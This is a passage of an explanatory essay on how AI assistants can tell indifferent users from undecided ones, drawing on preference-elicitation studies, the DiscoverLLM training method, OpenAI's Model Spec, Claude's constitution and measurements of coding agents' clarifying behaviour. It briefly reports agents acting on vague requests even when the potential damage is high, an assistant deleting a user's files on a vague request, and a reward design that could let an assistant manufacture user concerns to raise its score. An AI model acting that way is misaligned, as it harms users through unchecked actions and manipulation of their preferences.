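The gains roughly doubled while participants answered about two fewer questions. After adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions answered, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024). These adjusted figures are harder to interpret than the averages because training changed how many questions participants answered.

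The effects are reliable but small. The model a participant used explains less than 1% of the variation between sessions in either gain. M R and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores don't measure whether participants liked the pictures more.

The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer than the other model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. It asked fewer yes/no questions and more questions like "What should be included in the background?" Its sessions were shorter because people answered fewer questions. For the same number of questions, sessions with the two models took about the same time.

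### What a weight near zero can represent

M R and colleagues define the user's utility as the total weight of the facts that the result gets right, divided by the total weight of all the facts. A weight of zero represents indifference, and a weight near zero represents a user who barely cares. If napkin colour has a weight of zero, for example, an evening with white napkins scores the same as one with cream napkins.

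Their weights don't quite measure this, though. The model that assigned them estimated how much the image would change if the fact were different, on a scale from "barely noticeable" to "defining feature". A small logo in the corner would probably get a low weight, but it might be the only detail that matters to a user whose firm owns it.

The training reward also left out the weights, so an assistant got the same reward for recovering a fact with a weight of 0.1 as for one with 0.9. M R and colleagues report that this made no difference to their comparisons, because scores with and without the weights were almost perfectly correlated. The weights still affected training indirectly. The program hid facts with higher weights more often, so questions about them were more likely to recover something.

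The assistant also had a reason to avoid asking about anything the description left out. The simulated user answers such questions by saying it has no preference, which brings no reward and uses up a question. In the check of its answers to the two trained versions, 15% and 17% were "no preference" answers. This is the closest the training comes to teaching the assistant not to bother indifferent users. But "no preference" here means only that the person who described the photograph didn't mention the detail, which may still matter, as Fara's wish for a fish did.

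The weights also don't depend on the rest of the picture, so a single weight for napkin colour can't represent a user who wants green napkins at a party but doesn't care about their colour at a dinner.

### No place for an undecided user

As in the benchmarks that delete details, the hidden description gives every fact a single value, so the simulated user can never say it hasn't decided. If a description of the retirement evening didn't mention the type of evening, the simulated user would say it had no preference.

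Changing the weights doesn't solve this. A low weight would be wrong, because the user cares a great deal about the choice. Including both "Is it a dinner?" and "Is it a party?" with equal weight would give the dinner and the party the same score, as happened when the assistant averaged intimacy and fun, and the user would again look indifferent.

More realistic simulated users may still not represent people who haven't decided what they want. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated customers to reproduce 13 behaviours drawn from patterns in the ThoughtTrace dataset, such as hiding the criteria they will use to judge the result, gradually changing their demands and failing to cooperate with questions. These users are harder to deal with, but they can only withhold information they already have. A customer who keeps changing their demands may resemble someone whose preferences are still forming,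 but the simulator could produce the same behaviour for a user who knew what they wanted all along.

A simulated user's replies may express the difference between indifference and indecision without the training making use of it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an assistant asking a simulated user about preferences the user never mentioned. The user twice replies, "I don't have a strong preference about that", and once, "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best." The first reply sounds like indifference and the second could be indecision, but the paper's analysis counts four of the five answers as non-informative and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. The user did have preferences about other things, which the assistant never discovered.

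The people in M R and colleagues' study also had no reason to be undecided, because the photograph stayed on the screen. Some hedged, with answers such as "I think maybe gothic revival", but probably because they were unsure what the photograph showed. M R and colleagues say that, without further experiments, their conclusions may not extend to uncertain or changing preferences, or to decisions that users want the assistant to make.

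An assistant trained this way would probably treat "I don't know" much like "no preference", since neither answer gives it a fact to add. Its instructions for writing the final description are to fill in the most likely choice for any visually important detail left unspecified. If it planned retirement evenings the same way, it would give the torn user whichever kind of evening most people have.

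## Assistants trained to show options to users who have not decided

An assistant that asks "Dinner or party?" learns little if the user replies "I don't know." It could instead draft a plan for each, one with a menu and speeches and the other with a band and a buffet, and see how the user reacts. DiscoverLLM, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains assistants to do something similar for writing and drawing.

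### Eliciting an intent and discovering one

Kim and colleagues use "intent" to mean anything the user wants the result to have. An assistant *elicits* an intent by asking about something the user already wants. It helps the user *discover* an intent that the user hasn't formed yet and so couldn't state if asked. In the running example, the assistant needs to elicit the wish for vegetarian food and help the user discover the wish for a private room. The distinction draws on research about writers and designers, who often find out what they want by making something and looking at it.

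M R and colleagues' simulated user can look up any fact in a hidden description as soon as the assistant asks. Kim and colleagues' simulated user also has a hidden description, but can't use most of it at first.

To build it, they start with an existing piece, such as a short story. A language model lists the specific requirements that the piece meets, rewrites them in more and more general terms, and arranges them in trees. One branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". On average, a piece produced five or six trees with about 27 intents in total. A group of 38 crowdworkers checked a sample of 314 links between intents. They judged that 86% of the links joined intents about the same aspect of the piece, and that the lower intent was meaningfully more specific in 85% of those.

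The simulated user begins with a few general intents and can discover a specific one only after discovering the more general one above it. Each intent is in one of three states, and its current state determines what the simulated user may say about it.

| State of "a cat" | What the simulated user can say |
|---|---|
| Undiscovered | That the subject doesn't feel right, without knowing why |
| Emerging | That it might be a smaller, more domestic animal |
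| Discovered | That it should be a cat and not a dog |

A language model compares each assistant reply with the intents that the simulated user could discover next. If the reply is a draft about a cat or a question that specifically mentions cats, the user immediately discovers the intent "a cat".

Near misses also help, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. If the assistant suggests a dog, a hamster and a rabbit, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Every intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1. If the total exceeds the threshold, the intent moves up one state and the threshold returns to its starting value. If not, the program subtracts the total from the threshold, so the next near miss is more likely to move the intent up.

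### The essay example

For the user who wanted a personal essay about a hard lesson, the branch runs from "unique tone" to "personal but composed" to "personally revealing but emotionally restrained". At first, the user has discovered only that they want a unique tone. The question "What type of unique tone?" mentions nothing lower on the branch, so the user can't answer it.

The assistant then writes a very emotional draft, which is personal but not composed. If the program counts this as one near miss and the threshold for "personal but composed" is 0.2, the intent begins to emerge, and the user can hint that the draft is too much. The toned-down draft is another near miss, after which the user can ask outright for something personal but composed. A draft that is both revealing and restrained completes the branch. With a threshold of 0.6, each change of state would have taken three near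 misses instead of one.

Asking whether the essay should be personal but composed would also have worked, because the simulated user would have recognised the idea immediately. In this simulation, the assistant's reply has to contain a concrete possibility, which can be in a question or a draft.

### The reward and what the assistants learned

For each reply, the assistant's reward is

(number of newly discovered intents) − min(0.001 × max(0, L − 250), 1),

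where L is the length of the reply in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. A reply of 650 tokens that leads to two discoveries earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The length penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh even one discovery. (In one later stage of training, the penalty started at 500 tokens.)

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. To generate training conversations, they had two other language models each write a reply at every turn and kept the reply with the higher reward. They then trained the small models to imitate these conversations, to prefer the higher-reward replies to the lower-reward ones, or both. They trained one version of Qwen further, using the reward directly.

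The table gives discovery scores after five turns with the simulated user, for the most fully trained version of each model. The scores exclude intents that every model uncovered and intents that no model uncovered, so they are not percentages of all the intents hidden in the trees. CollabLLM is a version of Llama that other researchers trained to collaborate, mainly by asking clarifying questions.

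| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, told to help users discover intents | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.7 |

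Training helped in five of the six cases, though only slightly for Qwen's drawings. Kim and colleagues think that in technical writing, DiscoverLLM varied conventions that every article had to follow.

Discovering more didn't always lead to a better final piece. In creative writing, the Llama version in the table met 28.4% of the most specific requirements that the researchers scored, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. In drawing, it met 37.0%, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model.

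CollabLLM did worse because it mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Llama did the same when instructed to help users discover their intents, while Qwen, given the same instructions, offered concrete options. This result depends partly on the design of the simulation, which gives no credit for a general question about an undiscovered intent. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to deal with users who haven't discovered their intents, but it can't show how many real users are like this.

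In creative writing, the version of Qwen with the highest discovery score also mixed single drafts with options or questions most evenly. The untrained model offered a single draft at every turn in 91% of three-turn stretches, while the version trained only by imitation offered options or asked questions at every turn in 43% of them. In one conversation about a story whose corporate fugitive is secretly the chief executive, the untrained model kept revising the same story after vague feedback. DiscoverLLM offered three different directions, and the simulated user discovered that it wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

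DiscoverLLM still scored 6% to 9% above the best alternative when Kim and colleagues used other language models to play the user or changed the rules for near misses. It also matched the target document most closely when they switched to CollabLLM's simulated user, which is given the document's intended content from the start. Training an assistant to help undecided users therefore need not make it worse at helping users who know what they want.

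### Seventy-five people

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: Qwen without training, Qwen with instructions to help users discover their intents, or DiscoverLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% gave a rating of 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with the extra instructions. These percentages would fit groups of 25, or 21, 20 and 18 people. A difference of one person between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model is very weak evidence that people preferred DiscoverLLM. However, DiscoverLLM's users did reach high satisfaction earlier, by their third message.

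Their comments are more informative about the effects of showing options. One person wrote that the assistant "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found the options overwhelming or rather standardised. Someone using the untrained model with instructions said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own". It's hard to tell from such comments whether the assistant found an existing preference or supplied a new one, because someone who likes an unexpected idea might well feel that the assistant had anticipated their thinking.

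### What two drafts are worth

Asking the user to choose between the dinner and the party was worth 0, because "I don't know" left the assistant with a booking worth 0.5 on average. Now suppose the assistant shows the user a plan for each evening, and the user settles on one of them with probability 0.8. The assistant then books that evening, which is worth 1. With probability 0.2, the user is still undecided, and either booking is worth 0.5 as before. The value of showing the plans is

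0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Showing napkins to a user who doesn't care about the colour is worth 0, because either colour was already worth 1. Showing is therefore worth different amounts to indifferent and undecided users, while asking is worth the same to both. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is undecided with probability q and otherwise indifferent. Showing the plans then has an expected value of 0.4q, so if the effort of reading them takes away 0.1 for the user, the assistant should show them when q is more than one quarter.

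The 0.8 is only an illustration, but a small study gives a rough idea of how often examples help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could state a preference or request examples or a technical explanation. Everyone requested help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of cases where they had asked for an explanation.

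These figures may be too high for real purchases. Any preference people wrote down counted, even a weak one, and some people may have written something because the researchers asked them twice. In a fairer test, researchers would ask another group the same question twice without showing them anything in between.

The study also shows that examples don't suit every detail. Our user might need photographs to form a view about the private room, but an explanation to choose between a hire fee and a minimum spend on food and drink. People differed in which kind of help they needed for the same feature.

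Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who needed this kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start. When it had to help the customer form those preferences over five turns, the customer ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. In some of the failures, the right item was on the final list but the customer hadn't learned enough to recognise it.

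### Judging the evening by a later preference

The value of 0.4 depends on the assumption that the user will judge the booking by the preference they form after seeing the plans. Suppose the party plan has a lively description of the band, while the dinner plan is just a menu. The user chooses the party, but would have chosen the dinner if it had the better description. The calculation still gives 0.4, because it measures only how often the user forms a preference that the booking can match, regardless of what shaped that preference.

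The napkin calculation also assumed that seeing samples wouldn't change the user's preferences. Suppose the samples make the user prefer green, so that any other colour is now worth only 0.9, and the venue has green napkins 70% of the time. The napkins are then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average, down from 1. Showing the samples has made the user slightly worse off, even without counting the time it took. In the standard calculation, free information can't have a negative value because the assistant can always ignore it, but here the information also changes the user, who can't so easily go back to not caring.

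Creating a preference can also benefit the user. The user who didn't care about place cards but loved the sample with old photographs of the colleague will have a better evening because the assistant showed it. So an assistant shouldn't avoid creating preferences altogether, but it needs to consider whether the user will be glad to have them.

### Where the trees differ from users

Kim and colleagues fix the tree before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only help the simulated user find existing preferences, not form new ones. An assistant could behave the same way with a real user who has no such tree, and every suggestion the user accepted would seem to reveal a preference they already had.

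This is worrying because the reward adds 1 for every discovered intent, whether it concerns the main character or a minor detail of the setting. Raising something outside the tree doesn't affect the reward unless it makes the reply too long. If developers used the same reward with real people and counted the preferences those people expressed, an assistant could raise its score by getting them to care about details that hadn't mattered to them, such as napkins.

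The simulated users also never change their minds. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against the 75 conversations from their study with people and found a genuine reversal in only 4. One person moved from fantasy to something realistic, and another asked for rhyme after asking for free verse. But sessions averaged about 15 minutes, so the check can't show whether people would still want the same thing a day later, or over the weeks someone has to plan a retirement evening.

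A more basic limit is that the trees represent unformed preferences but not conflicted ones. If Kim and colleagues built a tree from a plan for a dinner, a simulated user who saw a plan for the party would treat it as a near miss that brought them closer to discovering they wanted the dinner. A real user torn between the two might like both plans and find it even harder to choose, because the dance floor and the speeches are now easier to picture. If the chance of settling falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of showing the plans falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

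The essay example contains something like a conflict between being revealing and being restrained, which is resolved because one essay can be both. The village hall might similarly combine the dinner and the party, so the assistant could also show a plan for using it. If no option combines the two, the user still has to give something up, and better drafts may not make that easier.

### Preferences that depend on the presentation

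DiscoverLLM's simulated user has the same hidden preferences whatever the assistant shows it. Many psychologists doubt that people have such fixed preferences. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them, so equivalent questions produce different answers.

In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price tend to start from the amount they could win, whereas people choosing a bet pay more attention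 to the chances.

An assistant may likewise get one answer when it asks which evening the user would prefer and another when it asks how much the user would pay for each.

Slovic describes another experiment that tests indifference more directly. People first adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered the two equally good. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute. If they had really been indifferent, their choices should not have shown this pattern. Perhaps the matching task failed to capture their preferences, or perhaps having to choose made them look for a reason, which gave them a preference. Either way, a user who calls two plans for an evening equally good may consistently favour one when they see the plans side by side.

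Slovic's claim is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't mean that people have no stable preferences. He also reports that economists eventually eliminated the preference reversals between bets in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. A user organising a single retirement evening doesn't get that kind of practice.

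*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Undecided users are therefore probably the most affected. If the user provisionally picks the party, that choice may strengthen the preference that the assistant then takes as its guide.

The set of options can also affect which one a user chooses. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) reports that people tend to choose the central options from a set of AI-generated designs. Those were simple choices about appearance, but a similar bias could lead a user to choose the village hall because it was between the other two plans. The study suggests showing small groups of options one after another, which might reduce the effect.

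### Found, created or hard to put into words

Suppose the user says they have no preference about the private room, then sees two photographs and immediately wants the room. They may have been undecided when they answered, they may have been indifferent until the photographs made them care, or they may have wanted privacy all along but couldn't describe it.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides evidence for this last explanation. People in the experiment communicated their preferences to an AI system better by making choices than by writing prompts, largely because they had difficulty putting their preferences into words. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. A quick reaction to a photograph could therefore reveal an unstated preference, and the assistant would be wrong to conclude that the user had been undecided.

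Other evidence suggests that people can readily explain a preference they didn't have. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain which was better. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many of their explanations praised the substituted answer. One participant called it "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

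So a user's good reasons for wanting the private room don't show that they wanted it before they saw the photograph. But Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text for a researcher and had little reason to care which answer was chosen, whereas a user would surely notice if their assistant booked a party instead of the dinner they had chosen. Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing. The experiment didn't measure whether people had been indifferent between the answers, so it can't show that indifferent people acquired a preference.

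To test whether showing options creates concerns, researchers could first ask people which napkin colours they would accept from a random draw, as Gerasimou did with gift cards. They could then show samples to half of those who accepted every colour, and offer everyone a small discount on a colour chosen at random. If people who had seen the samples refused the discount more often, the samples would have given some of them a preference. The researchers could also vary which colour had the most attractive photograph. If the favourite colour changed with the photograph, people were responding to the presentation. If most people favoured the same colour regardless of the photograph, the samples more likely helped them discover something about their own taste.

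An assistant can't run this experiment on one user, but it can make its drafts less likely to sway them. It can describe the dinner and the party in equal detail, and keep both plans rough. Kim and colleagues note that people find it hard to move away from a polished result once they have seen it, and recommend exploring in small steps. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors help construct their patients' preferences when they present treatment options. He had no simple rule for doing this well, but thought doctors should do it consciously and without dominating the patient.

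## What deployed assistants are told to do and what they do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow it. Developers who use these models in their own products add further instructions, and the software around a model also affects how often it asks the user questions.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI often revises its Model Spec. The February 2025 version included a guideline that the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override them.

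OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The spec tells the assistant to avoid such mistakes by working out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about the user's intent, and asking if necessary. This test resembles the value of information, but an action can depend on an assumption that doesn't matter to the user. For example, whether the assistant orders white or cream napkins depends on which it assumes the user likes, but an indifferent user would be equally happy with either.

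The same version fills some gaps with defaults. When a user asks for code, for example, the assistant must choose between a detailed explanation and code that simply runs. OpenAI argued that working this out from general principles each time would be impractical and make the model less predictable. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says agents are expected to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

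The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and drops most of the detailed instructions on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI now thinks style should depend on each user's preferences, as inferred from their comments and context. This could suit users better than one default for everyone, but a fixed default makes it easier for them to learn what they will get if they say nothing.

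In another example Infobae describes, a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. An assistant comparing venues could write, "I've put conversation first, because you did last time." A user who prefers dancing but hasn't said so can correct that in one reply, while a user torn between the two may not know whether it needs correcting.

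Another passage, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is more relevant to the torn user. OpenAI advises that the model consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think more carefully, for instance before sending an angry email. But the model should only help the user reflect. Even if it can predict the user's choice, it should not act as though the user had already chosen.

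This rule can conflict with the value-of-information calculation. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user will choose the party. Booking it now is worth 0.95 on average, while holding both venues until the user decides is worth 0.9, as in the earlier example. The calculation therefore favours booking now, whereas OpenAI's rule favours waiting.

The rule protects undecided users, but it doesn't help the model tell them apart from users who don't care. A user who doesn't care what colour the napkins are hasn't chosen one either, and never will, so a model that waited for a decision on every open detail would never order the napkins.

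### When OpenAI wants the model to ask

In one of the new version's worked examples, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI rejects ordering without mentioning the allergy. It also rejects adding the note without asking, because the user gave that information in a different context. The allergy is like the vegetarian food in the running example.

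Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If this user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check that they want to make an exception, and order it if they do. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask. The fondant request comes closer to a conflict, because the user wants the dessert but also wants to be someone who doesn't order it. OpenAI has the model follow the most recent confirmed instruction. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly.

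Vague permission also has limits. In another of Clubic's examples, the user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives the fee only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Before it books a business trip to London, it should propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then keep to both even if exceeding them would benefit the user.

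thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That seems fair here. None of the examples above involves a user who has thought about two good options and still can't choose. OpenAI has also said, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

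### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its document for the Claude models, on 21 January 2026. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating "good values and judgment" to imposing strict rules and decision procedures, so Claude has to judge for itself whether to ask about a gap in a request.

According to the constitution, Claude should interpret a user's immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the content to change much. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request, so if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. It should also respect the user's implicit standards and preferences.

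These are all things the user wants, whether or not the request mentions them. Vegetarian food is clearly one of them, but napkin colour isn't, because the user has no preference about it. The dinner and the party are harder to classify, since the user wants the intimacy of one and the fun of the other. Offering several words for "happy" suits both a user who would accept any of them and one who will recognise the right word on seeing it. Listing five words takes very little effort, though, while finding and comparing five venues takes time.

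Neither OpenAI's rule about predictions nor Anthropic's account of what users want includes a test for telling whether a user doesn't care about a detail or hasn't decided on it. A capable model might still work this out from context, so the rules alone don't show how assistants treat the two kinds of user.

### Why Claude Code stops

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 18 February 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how often and why an assistant in everyday use consults people. It covers Claude Code, a programming agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns, which end when Claude stops work, and 500,000 interruptions by users.

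| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice is a separate category from clarifying a vague request, and nearly three times as common. Claude analysed each pause together with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons, and Anthropic's staff then merged some groups and edited their names. Privacy rules kept the staff from inspecting the underlying conversations, so they couldn't check the labels directly. The boundary between the two categories may also be unclear, because one natural way to clarify a vague request is to offer two approaches.

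Like LHAW's labels, these categories describe what an agent did, not its user's attitude. Suppose Claude asks whether to store some data in a file or a database. One user may not care, another may have already wanted a database, and a third may never have considered the question. All three pauses would count towards the 35%. The table also counts only the offers, so it doesn't show how many users picked an approach at once, asked for more explanation or told Claude to choose.

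Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it stops.

In 32% of the interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, so they had presumably noticed something and cared enough to step in. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements. Some of those users may have discovered what they wanted by watching Claude work, as the writers in DiscoverLLM's simulation do, but others may have had new instructions from their boss.

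Nearly all of this concerns programming, where users can run the code to see whether they like the result, whereas they can't test a retirement evening in advance. Anthropic did find agents that make restaurant reservations in products its customers built on Claude. It rated these agents' autonomy low, at about 3 or 4 out of 10, which suggests that they mostly followed explicit instructions.

### How often coding agents ask when a request is vague

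Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how the same agent responds when a request is made clearer, which usage data can't show. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or silencing an alert. For each family, they wrote 32 versions of the request, 2,208 in total, and kept the files, tools and correct action the same.

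The versions combine four levels of clarity about what to do, four about which object to do it to, and two levels of potential damage. The clearest requests name one object exactly, while the vaguest may say only "the old one" when several objects fit. Potential damage is low if the action affects a contained system and high if it affects one that other people rely on.

Ji and colleagues ran each of three models in one or two *harnesses*, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Anthropic makes the harness Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and OpenCode works with models from several companies. The agents could act without asking for permission. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent acted, asked a question, deferred (for instance by only writing a plan) or refused.

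| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

The first column is rounded, and the Codex figure averages its rates at the two levels of damage. A few runs fit none of the four categories. A language model sorted the runs without an action into the other three categories, and a person who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 85.

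The choice of model made the largest difference. In OpenCode, Haiku asked more than 20 times as often as DeepSeek-v4. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but the harness made only a slight difference for Haiku. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they didn't test this by adding or removing one. The harnesses may differ in other ways that affect asking, such as their standing instructions. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

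All the agents asked questions more often as the object became less clear. Vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. For Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question went from 30% at the clearest level to 34%, 63% and then 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can see several old branches and ask which one the user means, but a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about. An assistant planning the retirement evening might similarly ask which of three Italian restaurants to book, but not ask what sort of evening the user wants.

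Across all configurations, agents acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). An assistant that used the value of information to decide when to ask would act less often when a mistake could do more damage.

UnderSpecBench has one intended action for each task, so like the benchmarks that delete details, it can't show how an agent treats a user who hasn't decided. It does show that how often an assistant asks questions depends heavily on the model, and sometimes on the harness. So if an assistant doesn't ask about the party, the user can't conclude that it considered the matter and found it unimportant.

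### What accepting a default shows

Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they receive, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. Anthropic gave users' fatigue with these requests as one reason for offering a more automatic mode. It also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of them, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

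Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every step and instead watching for problems. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users finding a setting they had wanted all along. A user who turns approval off has decided to delegate in general, much like saying "you decide", and that reveals little about their view of any single choice Claude then makes.

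An accepted default doesn't reveal much more, even if the assistant announces it. In an invented example, 100 users receive the message "I'll book the quiet dinner unless you tell me otherwise." Half of each group below miss the message, so the assistant books their dinner. Of those who read it, everyone who wants the party objects, and half of the undecided users ask the assistant to wait.

| Attitude to dinner or party | Users | Accept | Object or ask to wait |
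|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wants the dinner | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wants the party | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Undecided | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Of the 85 users who accept, 40 are indifferent. An acceptance therefore raises the probability that a user is indifferent only from 40% to 47%, and lowers the probability that they are undecided from 20% to about 18%. An objection is much more informative because no indifferent user objects in this example.

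Requiring a "yes" before booking would protect users who missed the message but not those who approve without reading, and with an approval rate of 93%, there could be many of them. Most of Wu's participants failed to report that a researcher had swapped their chosen answer, which is another reason not to assume that people check what they are shown.

A company could learn more by varying the default. If the assistant told half the users that it would book the party, those who had a preference and read the message (only 20 in 100 in the example) would end up with the same evening under either default. Most of the others would go along with whatever the assistant proposed, and the company still wouldn't know whether they were indifferent, undecided or hadn't noticed. Records of who opened the message would help to identify the last group. To tell the other two apart, the assistant would again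 need to offer a separate reply for users who haven't decided.
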